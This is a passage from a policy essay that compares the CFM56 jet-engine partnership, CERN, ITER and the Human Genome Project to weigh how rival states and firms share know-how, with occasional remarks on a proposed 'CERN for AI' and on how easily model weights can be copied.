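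The locked room that hid GE's core mattered most in the early years, before the engine was on sale. Airlines have to take engines apart to repair them, so after that GE had to rely on the core being difficult to reproduce. The weights of an AI model lack that protection, because anyone who copies the file can run it.

The partners also need an interface that stays the same long enough for each to work separately. For the 737, engineers reduced the fan's diameter and the engine's thrust, but changes on that scale came only with a new version. If the core's requirements had changed every few weeks, Snecma's engineers would have had to follow GE's work closely and would have learned much more about it.

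Know-how is harder to contain when problems arise during development. The study in Connor's file warned that engineers in joint teams naturally share what they know to get the job done. It also predicted that if a partner ran into serious trouble, Pratt & Whitney would send its own experts to help rather than let the project fail. The officials thought it impossible to estimate how much know-how would be shared in these ways.

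Copying would also have taken a long time to detect. Engines typically took five to ten years to develop, so according to the study, the effects of leaked know-how would stay hidden for at least five years. A company that used stolen technology in a new airliner engine would eventually have to show it to regulators and customers, and Snecma would have risked its half of CFM's revenue by doing so. But GE would have had little chance of noticing if Snecma had used only a few of GE's ideas in early research.

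Finally, the junior partner has to accept its lesser role, as Snecma did because it wanted to improve its international standing. Rolls-Royce was already one of the world's three leading engine makers, and officials were sure it would reject the terms Snecma had accepted. Pratt & Whitney also expected to learn as much from Rolls-Royce as it taught. In July 1976 President Ford therefore approved a licence that let the two companies design the JT10D's core together. They could exchange only the know-how they needed for their own tasks, and Pratt & Whitney needed government permission to share the technologies it had listed as its "crown jewels." The two smaller partners, MTU of Germany and Fiat of Italy, could not take part in the core work.

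## CERN: states share a laboratory for research without a product

GE kept the core of the CFM56 locked away because competitors could have profited from copying it. The states that run CERN have had much less reason to hide things from one another, because the laboratory sells no product. It accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light, studies what comes out when they collide, and publishes the results. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty in 1953, and it now has 25 members.

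### How CERN was founded

Founding CERN took much more work than the early proposals described in the short history on its website. That history credits a handful of scientists with imagining a European laboratory. The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal in December 1949, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi brought a resolution to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in June 1950.

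Lew Kowarski, who took part from the early private talks and so was hardly a neutral observer, describes CERN's beginnings in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). By his account, a new accelerator in California was producing discoveries by 1947, and no European country seemed willing to pay to keep up. Several leading physicists were then advising the UN commission on atomic energy, where they learned to work with diplomats. Pierre Auger of France, Hendrik Kramers of the Netherlands and the American Robert Oppenheimer discussed a joint laboratory there. Edoardo Amaldi built support in Italy. *Cern's Early History Revisited* (Khan, 2005) traces his part back to a trip to Massachusetts in 1946.

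The project's link to politics came through France, where Raoul Dautry ran the atomic energy commission. He was also a leader of the European Movement, which campaigned for joint institutions in Western Europe. At the movement's conference in Lausanne, he read out de Broglie's proposal for an international research institution with more money than any national laboratory. De Broglie had not mentioned nuclear physics, but Dautry added it in his own speech.

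Rabi's resolution authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories, without naming a continent or a science. Kowarski recalled that Rabi's speech did not specify a field either, but *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (The New York Times, 1950) reported the next day that he had proposed a nuclear physics laboratory "complete with cyclotron," an early type of accelerator. According to CERN's archives, Rabi "added his support" to an existing campaign. His support still mattered, because it showed European governments publicly that the United States would welcome the laboratory.

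The resolution came with no money for a detailed study. Auger, who ran UNESCO's natural sciences department, turned what UNESCO (2006) calls "still only a general idea" into a project. Italy, France and Belgium pledged about $10,000 to get him started. He picked the experts himself and had them report to him, whereas governments setting up a joint scientific body usually began by appointing experts to negotiate for them. When he called governments to a conference in December 1951, he could show them worked-out plans. He invited all of UNESCO's European members, but the Eastern European ones did not reply.

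Auger's experts recommended an accelerator "second to none in the world" and a smaller, conventional one that could start work sooner. At first they asked governments only for a provisional organisation, which would spend $200,000 to $250,000 on planning and give the plans to every member. Eleven governments signed up in February 1952, and enough of them ratified within three months because so little money was at stake. Britain stayed an observer until the full treaty. When that treaty came into force in September 1954, CERN already had 120 staff and builders had been digging in Geneva for four months, spending that would have been wasted if parliaments had refused to ratify.

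The founders also chose the field of research carefully. Atomic energy attracted both public money and secrecy. High-energy physics was close enough to benefit from the interest in atomic energy, but far enough from uranium fission that governments had few secrets to protect. This choice probably made openness possible.

### Money, votes and staff

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), amended in 1971, bars work "for military requirements" and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. This openness doesn't extend to its members' other knowledge, because a member can withhold any of its own information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security.

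Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, though the council can cap or adjust a member's share. CERN's scale for 2026 gives these payments:

| Member | Share | Payment, million Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 251.9 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 185.7 |
| France | 13.0% | 159.7 |
| Italy | 9.6% | 118.8 |
| Spain | 7.0% | 86.4 |
| 19 other members | 34.7% | 427.6 |
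| Estonia (smallest payment) | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Total | 100% | 1,232.1 |

Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote. A budget needs the approval of two thirds of the members voting, so the 17 smallest contributors could pass one against the wishes of the other eight, who pay 77% of it. This would be unwise, because a large member can threaten to leave. The contribution formula's main advantage is that members don't have to argue about how much each benefits.

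A state that joins late must also pay towards equipment the others have already bought, so it gains less by waiting. The Convention has no strict fair-return rule like the one that caused problems for the joint European fighter, although CERN's purchasing rules give some preference to companies from countries that have won few contracts.

CERN employs its own staff, who may not take instructions from any government. They also have no outside company to protect, unlike the engineers on loan to SEMATECH, whose employers could tell them not to share what they knew.

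Members also had to agree on a single site, and they considered Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem and a town near Paris. Some experts wanted to build around an existing national centre, notably the one in Copenhagen, but the members chose a new laboratory in Geneva, whose voters approved it in a referendum. Members faced the same choice again in the 1960s, when they wanted a much larger accelerator and several countries offered to host it. After years of argument, they built it next to the first laboratory.

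### How far the members were rivals

CERN's members competed in trade, arms and atomic energy, and its founders kept the laboratory away from all three. They did care about prestige and keeping talented people. De Broglie wanted to stop physicists leaving for North America, according to Khan. But the Europeans shared this problem, and a French physicist lost little if a German colleague learned the same thing about a particle.

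Even laboratories that raced each other shared important ideas. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, invented strong focusing, which keeps a particle beam narrow and made much higher energies practical. American experts helped CERN use the idea, which few companies would do for a competitor. Both laboratories then built similar machines, and CERN finished first, in November 1959.

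CERN's research has occasionally had great commercial value. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, and in 1993 CERN let everyone use it free of charge. Most of the companies that grew rich from it were American, although the United States was not a member of CERN. The members accepted this easily because they had never expected to make money from CERN.

CERN is therefore good evidence that states can jointly fund and run a very expensive machine for decades. It is much weaker evidence that rivals will share knowledge they could use against each other, which a "CERN for AI" would probably require.

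### Two teams search for the same particle

CERN builds and runs the accelerators, but outside researchers do most of the work on the experiments. In 2024 Dawn put their number at about 17,000, most of them based at their home institutes, while CERN employs fewer than 3,000 staff. A university might design part of a detector, build it with money from its own government, send it to Geneva and then help run it. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes contributed parts made from more than a million old brass shell casings from the Soviet Navy.

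The researchers also compete. CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), sends protons around a 27-kilometre ring. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors at different points on the ring to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in the 1960s. The detectors had different magnets and sensors, and each team analysed its own data. The teams also tried to keep their results from each other until they were ready, so that one team's findings would not bias the other's.

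On 4 July 2012 both teams announced a new particle about 133 times as heavy as a proton. Random background events would produce a signal as strong as either team's only about once in 3.5 million tries. But that figure assumes the detector and the analysis worked properly, which a second experiment helps to check. If each team had a 1% chance of making a mistake that created a false signal at that mass, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of both making one would be 1 in 10,000.

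The two teams were not completely independent, because they used the same accelerator and many of the same theoretical predictions. Two teams can also see the same false signal by chance. In December 2015 both reported weak signs of a particle much heavier than the Higgs boson, at about the same mass, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The signs disappeared when the teams collected more data the next year.

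The ATLAS and CMS teams deliberately duplicated a lot of work. They could afford to because they shared the accelerator, and a second detector cost far less than a second LHC would have. Chipmakers do much the same with EUV machines, though the physicists publish their results.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The United States tried to build a larger accelerator, mostly on its own. The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas would have had a ring more than 80 kilometres around and about three times the energy of the LHC. President Reagan approved it in 1987 as an American project. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion that year to more than $8 billion in 1991 and about $11 billion by 1993.

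As the cost of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) grew, the US government looked for foreign money, especially from Japan. But it had already chosen the design and the site, so other countries would have been paying for an American machine with little say over it. Japan never committed to a large contribution. The project also lost support at home. Many states had competed to host it, and their representatives had less reason to vote for it once Texas won in 1988. It also competed with the space station for money when Congress wanted to reduce the deficit. Congress cancelled the SSC in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

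CERN approved the LHC 14 months after Congress cancelled the SSC. Florencia Canelli, a Swiss delegate to CERN's council, argues in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026) that the main difference between the two projects was the willingness to finish. She is right that the LHC was not easy. Some members were reluctant to pay, and CERN cut about 800 permanent jobs to afford it. But CERN also had practical advantages. It could put the LHC in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier accelerator, and its treaty gave it a steady income, while the SSC needed a new vote in Congress every year. The United States eventually contributed about half a billion dollars to the LHC.

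### The end of cooperation with Russia

CERN's links with Russian institutes dated from 1967 and survived the Cold War. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and later decided to let its agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. Russia had never been a member, so the council did not need to expel it. The agreement with Belarus expired in June 2024. According to CERN (2023), such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice.

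About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion. By 2024 the decision affected fewer than 500, and about 90 had found positions elsewhere that let them stay. Physics Today reported that CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running costs and planned equipment worth 50 million francs. The ATLAS team had to transfer Russian colleagues' tasks and know-how to other institutes.

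Members kept some ties with Russia. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, is an international organisation with its own agreement, and CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that it still participates, under restrictions. Critics of this exception point out that Russia supplies nearly 80% of the institute's budget and that it works with many institutes under sanctions. Defenders want to keep a means of contact for after the war. Both sides have a point, but the institute does not seem very international when 93% of its employees are Russian.

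### Who would pay for the next collider

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a 91-kilometre ring that would study the Higgs boson much more precisely. The first stage would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion), according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). In May 2026 the council unanimously made the FCC the preferred successor to the LHC, but this did not commit anyone to paying for it. CERN (2026) intends to have a funding plan ready in time for a decision by 2028. If members approve the collider, construction would start in the early 2030s and experiments around 2045.

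According to Scientific American, Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's previous director-general, said the existing budget could cover 65% of the first stage. That leaves about 5.4 billion francs to find. *Regrouping for success* (Fountas, 2026) lists two possible sources: €3 billion in a draft European Union budget and €860 million in pledges from private donors. If all of that arrived, CERN would be nearly 2 billion francs short. If its own budget could cover only half the cost, the shortfall would be about 4 billion.

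CERN is asking members and outsiders for extra contributions, in cash or in kind. ITER's members are building their fusion reactor mainly through in-kind contributions. Germany has been the most open about its doubts. In 2024 its research ministry said it could not afford an expected share of €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that Mark Thomson, Gianotti's successor, was still trying to persuade European governments in October 2026. Germany has one of the council's 25 votes, but the project would be very hard to pay for without German money.

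A smaller version would save about 15%, or 2.3 billion francs. CERN could not save much more without giving up the ring, because digging the tunnel accounts for over a third of the cost. Some physicists would prefer a cheaper linear collider, and others object to committing to a plan that would take most of the century.

China had planned a similar collider but left it out of its 2026–2030 plan. Yifang Wang, who leads that project, told Physics Today that Chinese physicists would seek their government's support for joining the FCC instead. If CERN has not approved the FCC by 2029, they will propose their own collider to the Chinese government again.

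## ITER: seven members build a fusion reactor from separate national contributions

CERN's members pay mainly in cash, and the laboratory decides how to spend it. The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, instead make about nine tenths of their contributions in kind, mostly as finished components that a central organisation has to fit together. The reactor is about 18 years late, partly because of how the members divided the work.

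### What the reactor is for

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. When deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, combine to make helium, a little of their mass turns into energy. According to Scientific American's *The Problems with ITER and the Fading Dream of Fusion Energy*, fusion fuel can release around three times as much energy per kilogram as uranium. But hydrogen nuclei repel each other, so a reactor has to heat them to more than 100 million degrees. No solid material survives contact with gas that hot, called plasma. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber whose magnets hold the plasma away from the walls.

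ITER's designers want it to produce about 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. This tenfold gain counts only the heat that enters the plasma, not the power needed to run the magnets, refrigerators and pumps. The ITER agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), obliges the host to provide 120 megawatts of electricity continuously and up to 500 megawatts in pulses. ITER will not generate electricity, so even if it works, someone will still have to build a demonstration power plant.

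### From Geneva to the 2006 agreement

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed on little about nuclear weapons. The last item of their joint statement called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion but committed neither country to building anything (Reagan Library, 1985). The White House (1985) added that any cooperation would strictly follow COCOM rules, the Western controls on technology exports to communist countries.

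The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe then designed a reactor together. They first expected it to cost $5 billion, but the estimate had doubled by the mid-1990s. The United States left in 1998, largely because of the expense, and the remaining partners hurriedly redesigned the machine at half the size and cost. In 2003 the United States returned and China and South Korea joined, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics.

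The six members then spent 18 months arguing about where to build the reactor, with three favouring Cadarache in France and three favouring Rokkasho in Japan. In November 2004 the European Union suggested it could go ahead with just China and Russia, which ITER describes as "part threat, part actual prospect." Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for concessions set out in the Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *Joint Paper* (2005). Japan would pay 10% of the construction cost but supply 20% of the components, because Europe would place some of its own orders with Japanese industry. Japan would also fill 20% of the staff posts, and Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general. Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into other fusion projects in Japan.

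India joined in December 2005, and the seven members signed the agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006.

### How to pay for an eleventh of a reactor in parts

Europe is responsible for about 45.5% of the construction cost and each of the other six members for about 9.1%. In effect there are eleven equal shares, of which Europe has five. Most of each member's contribution is work by its own industry, so ITER achieves fair return almost automatically.

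ITER's seven members value the magnets, buildings and pumps they contribute in an artificial currency, the ITER unit of account, and they agreed on the value of each component in advance. A member that undertakes to supply a magnet worth 100 units gets credit for 100 units, whatever the magnet costs to make. This spares the members from auditing one another's factories, but nobody knows what ITER really costs. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports American estimates of $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion for the American share alone. That share is one of eleven, so the whole project would cost between $43 billion and $72 billion at those prices, although other members may well build more cheaply.

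Fixed credits give each member a reason to keep its own costs down, but not the costs it causes in the rest of the project. Suppose a member saves €10 million by making a part less precisely, and this adds €30 million to the shared cost of assembly. With a 9.1% share, the member pays €2.7 million of that and still saves €7.3 million overall.

The agreement made leaving difficult. No member could give notice to withdraw in the first ten years, and Europe, as host, can never withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. Members must unanimously approve the total budget, the cost shares and the choice of director-general.

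### Why everyone wanted the difficult parts

The agreement gives members more access to each other's inventions than to their know-how. If a member invents something while working on ITER, the others can use it free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the member must offer them a licence on terms at least as good as any outsider's. Members also have to license older patents that ITER's components depend on. But if a component depends on an older trade secret, only the central organisation can use the secret free of charge, to build and maintain the reactor. The owner only has to make its "best efforts" to license the secret to other members or sell them the part, and no member has to break its own export controls.

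A member that supplied only concrete would therefore have the right to use other members' inventions but no factory able to make them. Scientific American reports that Russia and Japan wanted the work to go to their state laboratories, while China and India wanted their industries to learn advanced technologies. Snecma had accepted a jet engine partnership in which it would never learn to make the core. ITER's members didn't need to compromise in this way, because none was far enough ahead to dictate terms.

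The superconducting magnets are the best example of what this achieved. Before ITER, world production of niobium-tin wire, which the strongest magnets need, was about 15 tonnes a year. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, reports that nine suppliers in six members' territories made almost 700 tonnes for ITER in about eight years. Europe then made ten of the large D-shaped magnets and Japan nine, including a spare. All the magnets were ready in 2025, about 17 years after work on them began. Barabaschi, who is ITER's director-general, presents this as a triumph, but a buyer who cared only about speed might have picked the two or three best wire makers and helped them to expand.

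### The vacuum vessel

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, is also the reactor's first barrier against radioactive leaks. It consists of nine sectors that fit together like the segments of an orange and weigh about 440 tonnes each. The members originally assigned seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea.

The central organisation had to join the sectors but did not hire the companies that made them. It signed a technical agreement with each member's domestic agency, a legally independent body that handles that member's contributions, and the agency chose the manufacturer. Soon after becoming director-general in 2015, Bigot explained in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* that the two contractors had different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, and that each had to make and test its own trial pieces. He said that every modification affected other components,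 and that the organisation, the agencies and the suppliers argued about it almost endlessly. He thought this had already cost tens of millions of euros, and that it was too late to change how the vessel was made.

South Korea took on two more vessel sectors in 2016, which left Europe with five, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*. Each sector consists of four segments, requires more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, and must match its design to within a few millimetres.

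The first completed sector went into the reactor pit in 2022, but later that year ITER announced that the sector would have to come out. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* describes two problems. Welding the four segments together had distorted the sectors' edges by more than the specified limit, so the automatic tools for joining one sector to the next could not work properly. The thermal shields, which keep heat away from the cold magnets, also had corroded cooling pipes.

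To repair the edges, workers had to weld metal into the low places and machine down the high ones. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the worst of the first three sectors would need about 400 kilograms of new metal. Inspectors had to check every repair by X-ray or ultrasound, because the vessel is a nuclear safety barrier. Workers replaced all of the shields' pipes. Assembly did not resume until September 2024.

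Bigot's warning about using two contractors does not really explain these defects. According to ITER, all nine sectors deviated from the design to some degree because the Korean and European manufacturers had used the same welding techniques, so a single contractor might have made the same mistake on every sector. The corrosion in the pipes was also unrelated to how the two contractors' sectors fitted together. The project's divided structure probably had more effect on how quickly anyone could respond, because the people assembling the vessel could not simply order a factory to stop.

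Other delays followed more directly from the division of work. After the hurried redesign, members competed for the big components, but nobody assigned some of the small connections between them. Gunther Janeschitz, a senior ITER scientist, recalled "holes between two of the components" that no member had agreed to fill. According to Bigot, a huge building for winding ring-shaped magnets stood unused for more than three years because the contracts for its tools were late.

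### The 2013 assessment and Bigot's reforms

The ITER agreement requires an independent review of management every two years. In 2013 the reviewers, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control." They considered its leadership weak and found that the central staff did not see the domestic agencies' success as necessary to their own. An Indian team had already raised many of the same problems in 2011.

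This time the council's members had more reason to act. Physics Today reported that Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the US Senate subcommittee responsible for the funding, was threatening to cut off the American contribution. In February 2014 the council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER, 2014).

One problem was national control of senior posts. The agreement forbids staff to take instructions from governments, yet each member had a deputy director-general who ran a department and also acted as that member's official representative. Osamu Motojima, the director-general at the time, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified people. The council's chairman replied that Motojima had the power to do so but had not always resisted political pressure.

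Bigot accepted the job only on condition that he had authority over the whole project. He set up joint teams to solve technical problems and a board where the heads of the domestic agencies met his managers at least once a month. He also asked for a reserve fund so that urgent repairs would not have to wait for the members to agree on who should pay. According to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, the council kept a say only over his two deputies, and he could hire everyone else for skill. Staff at the four Asian agencies saw one another's faces for the first time in a video meeting he held eight years after the agreement took effect.

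Bigot's reforms had limits. The agencies remained legally separate, the members kept their work shares, and the vessel still came out wrong.

### The 2024 plan and the state of construction

In June 2024 Barabaschi presented the members with a new schedule. The table shows how ITER's expected dates have moved.

| Year of estimate | Start of operation | Energy-producing fusion with tritium |
|---|---|---|
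| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2008 | 2019 | – |
| 2012 | late 2020 | 2026 at the earliest |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The planned start was ten years away in both 2006 and 2024. However, the last two rows overstate the most recent delay. Under the previous plan, ITER would have made only a brief test plasma in 2025, followed by years of further assembly. Under the new plan, it will start as a more complete machine, with its magnets at full strength and a serious research programme. The date for energy-producing fusion, which matters more, was delayed by only four years.

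ITER was originally expected to cost about €5 billion. Scientific American reported that the official figure was more than €20 billion by 2023, and e-mc2.gr's *Is the dream of nuclear fusion dead?* says the 2024 revision added about $5 billion. The council has broadly approved the schedule but has approved spending only to the end of 2028, subject to the governments' consent.

Construction has since gone well. Crews combine each vessel sector with its thermal shield and two D-shaped magnets to form a module, then lower it into the pit. They installed the sixth module almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh in late November 2026, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).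 Europe had delivered its final vessel sector in October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026).

A schedule written in 2024 is easier to beat than the one from 2006, and the vessel is still unfinished. Hochwarth (2026) explains in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* that twelve robots now have to weld the vessel's nine sectors together without distorting the ring.

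### Was the structure worth the delay?

ITER's defenders can point out that it has survived the end of the Soviet Union, American withdrawal and the war in Ukraine. CERN let its agreement with Russia expire in 2024, but ITER has kept Russia as a full member. Russia has supplied one of the ring-shaped magnets and some of the gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. The 2024 plan relies on Russia and Japan for more gyrotrons.

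The in-kind system probably helped keep Russia in. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and losing one would leave the machine without parts that others might need years to supply. A state that has promised only cash is much easier to replace. But members that can't easily leave may also keep paying for a project after it stops being worthwhile. Scientific American suggested as early as 2012 that institutional inertia was keeping ITER going.

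ITER has also trained industry, which is a real benefit if fusion power eventually works. Six members now have companies that can make superconducting wire to ITER's standard. Much of that experience will be less useful than the members hoped if fusion proves too expensive or later reactors use different magnets.

Critics are mostly right that ITER's structure sacrificed speed, though the project would have been slow under any management because nobody had built a tokamak of this size before. In 2024 it completed 30% more work than in any earlier year. The members still supply parts in kind, which suggests that this arrangement doesn't by itself prevent progress. By then the central management had more authority, but the project had also finished most of the difficult manufacturing, so it is hard to tell how much the reforms helped.

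### Private fusion companies

Private companies hope to overtake ITER with smaller machines. The table gives the position of three of them in 2025.

| Company | Money raised | Achieved | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems (US) | almost $3 billion | A large magnet with a field of 20 tesla, in 2021 | More fusion power than heating power in 2027 |
| Helion (US) | more than $1 billion | A plasma at 100 million degrees, in 2021 | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 |
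| Tokamak Energy (UK) | about $335 million, some of it public | A plasma at 100 million degrees, in 2022 | A pilot power plant in the mid-2030s |

None of the three had then produced more fusion power than it used to heat the plasma. Their dates, like ITER's, are promises, and companies that need investors have a reason to set optimistic ones. Commonwealth originally planned to have its test reactor, SPARC, working in 2025.

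Still, Commonwealth can choose and change its design and suppliers without asking six other governments, an advantage that ITER's members gave up. Its magnets use a newer kind of superconductor that was not available in suitable form when ITER's designers chose theirs around 2001. The newer material allows stronger magnets, which can confine a plasma in a much smaller machine that takes less time and money to build.

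SPARC would not fully replace ITER, because its pulses should last about ten seconds, while ITER's should last several minutes, long enough to study problems that a power plant would face. Commonwealth also depends on decades of publicly funded tokamak research, including work done for ITER. But if SPARC meets its 2027 target, a single company will demonstrate net fusion power twelve years before ITER's members expect to start using tritium.

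## The Human Genome Project: public laboratories share data while a company competes

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to read all three billion letters of human DNA. Its laboratories shared data, whereas ITER's members each build parts of one machine, so a badly made part from one country can delay all the others. In 1996 the laboratories agreed to publish their results almost as soon as they had them. A company, Celera Genomics, then used their data to compete with them.

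### Dividing up the genome

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy started the project with a planned budget of about $200 million a year for 15 years. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) report in *The Bermuda Triangle* that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and eventually China also took part.

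Sequencing DNA means working out the order of its letters. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred letters at a time, so scientists had to break DNA into fragments, read them and join the ones that overlapped. The public laboratories first divided the genome into large pieces and mapped where each belonged, then sequenced each piece separately.

Human geneticists were used to competing. Finding a single disease gene could take up to ten years, and the team that found it first stood to gain most of the credit and any patent. In *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, from the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute, David Haussler, who worked on the project, recalls that successful researchers normally kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. At meetings of scientists working on the same chromosome (one of the long DNA molecules that make up the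 genome), organisers worried that participants were revealing less and less.

The laboratories also divided the work by chromosome. The Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts planned to concentrate on chromosomes 9 and 17, France's national centre took on 3 and 14, and a Japanese group worked on 21. To avoid duplication, each centre registered the regions it intended to sequence. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, a claim lasted at most a year and could cover roughly three times as much DNA as the centre had released the year before. These limits prevented centres from reserving large regions they could not finish and gave them a reason to release data.

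### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed that the large centres put new sequence online every night. They had developed the practice while sequencing a worm whose genes had little commercial value. Their proposal covered every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters, even if it still contained errors. Until then, American funders had given laboratories six months to release their data.

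The agreement was looser than its reputation suggests. The participants promised to release data "as soon as possible" and expected daily release only in "some centres." NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, says that in April 1997 it first required its large centres to release sequences of at least 2,000 letters within 24 hours. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some centres were still releasing data only quarterly that year.

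Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the Bermuda meeting because he thought scientists needed more than a day to find out whether a machine had worked properly. Craig Venter, who then ran a nonprofit sequencing laboratory, also objected to requiring everyone to release data nightly. Their concern was reasonable, and the project partly addressed it by keeping unfinished and finished sequence separate, so users knew which kind they were getting.

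Prompt release removed most of the advantage of secrecy. If a centre found a gene that seemed to be involved in cancer, its competitors could start work on it the next morning, whereas previously the centre could have studied the gene for months before anyone else saw the sequence. The participants specifically wanted to prevent large centres from using public money to gain a privileged position.

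Publication also made raw sequence harder to patent, because an invention has to be new. Scientists could still patent a gene after working out what it did, and in the United States they had a year after publication to apply. Many other countries allowed no such delay, so the publication rule put German, French and Japanese scientists at a greater disadvantage.

The laboratories could also check one another's work more easily than SEMATECH's members, who could hardly tell what an engineer on loan was keeping back. A missing stretch of chromosome was obvious, and everyone could see how much each centre had produced. Elbert Branscomb, head of the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation" for centres that fell behind. In 1997 the centres set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters for most of the sequence, which would allow 300,000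 errors across the genome. To test the standard, they agreed that two centres would receive the same raw data from a third, reassemble it and compete to find mistakes.

The principles had no legal force, so the main funders enforced them by threatening to exclude anyone who did not comply. Germany's research ministry had let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months and had promised a group of drug and chemical companies a further three months' access before publication. In March 1997 American officials warned the ministry that Germany would not really be part of the project on those terms. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from these terms. Japan and France complied mostly through informal understandings, and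 China had to accept the principles before it could join in 1999.

The project could share its data this freely because it did not need to earn money from it. Leaks to rivals can discourage a private firm from doing research, but the NIH and the Wellcome Trust funded the project and wanted as many scientists as possible to use the data.

### Celera joins the race

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years. Its parent company also made the newest sequencing machines, which both Celera and the public project came to use. Venter said the parent company had invested more than $1 billion in Celera and the machines (The White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000).

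Celera skipped the mapping stage and used whole-genome shotgun sequencing. It broke up the entire genome at once, read the fragments and used computers to put them in order. This was faster, but human DNA contains many long passages that are almost identical. If a fragment matches 50 places in the genome, a computer may not be able to determine where it belongs. The public method made fragments easier to place by limiting the search to one large piece of the genome at a time.

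Celera planned to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of genes. The Washington Times (2000) reported that by April 2000 Celera had five large drug companies as customers, each paying between $5 million and $15 million a year. These companies knew that the public project would eventually release the same information for free, so they were mainly paying for a head start.

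Celera could download everything the public laboratories published, but the laboratories had no such access to Celera's data. NIH scientists accused the company of taking their work and "locking it up and selling it to subscribers." Celera was within its rights, since the public data came without restrictions. Its final version of the genome relied on those data, though the two sides argued for years over how much. The public project could discipline its own members by threatening to exclude them, but this threat was useless against Celera, which did not want to join.

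The public project responded by speeding up. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and in 1999 the project concentrated its work in five large centres. It moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and planned an earlier draft. The new machines would have sped up the work somewhat anyway, but competition probably helped. Venter had suggested that the public laboratories leave the human genome to Celera and sequence the mouse instead. That would have avoided a lot of duplicated work, but it would also have removed the pressure to finish early and left nobody to offer a free version of the sequence.

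### Failed talks and a truce

In October 1999 Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute approached Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who advised Celera, about working together. Negotiators met on 29 December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*, the public side offered Celera exclusive commercial rights to the merged data for six to twelve months, but Celera wanted five years. The public laboratories planned to finish their own sequence by 2003, so Celera's terms would have restricted the merged version for about two years after that. NHGRI's *Celera, 10/99--2/00* (2000) records that Celera also wanted all internet access to go through its own site, while the public side wanted at least one non-commercial site.

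One participant in the early contacts blamed their failure partly on the lack of a referee, according to *Rivals in the Race to Decode Human DNA Agree to Cooperate*. A referee might have calmed the negotiators, but the two sides also disagreed about money. Celera could not easily sell data that its partners were giving away, and the public laboratories could hardly justify their funding if they helped a company restrict access to the data.

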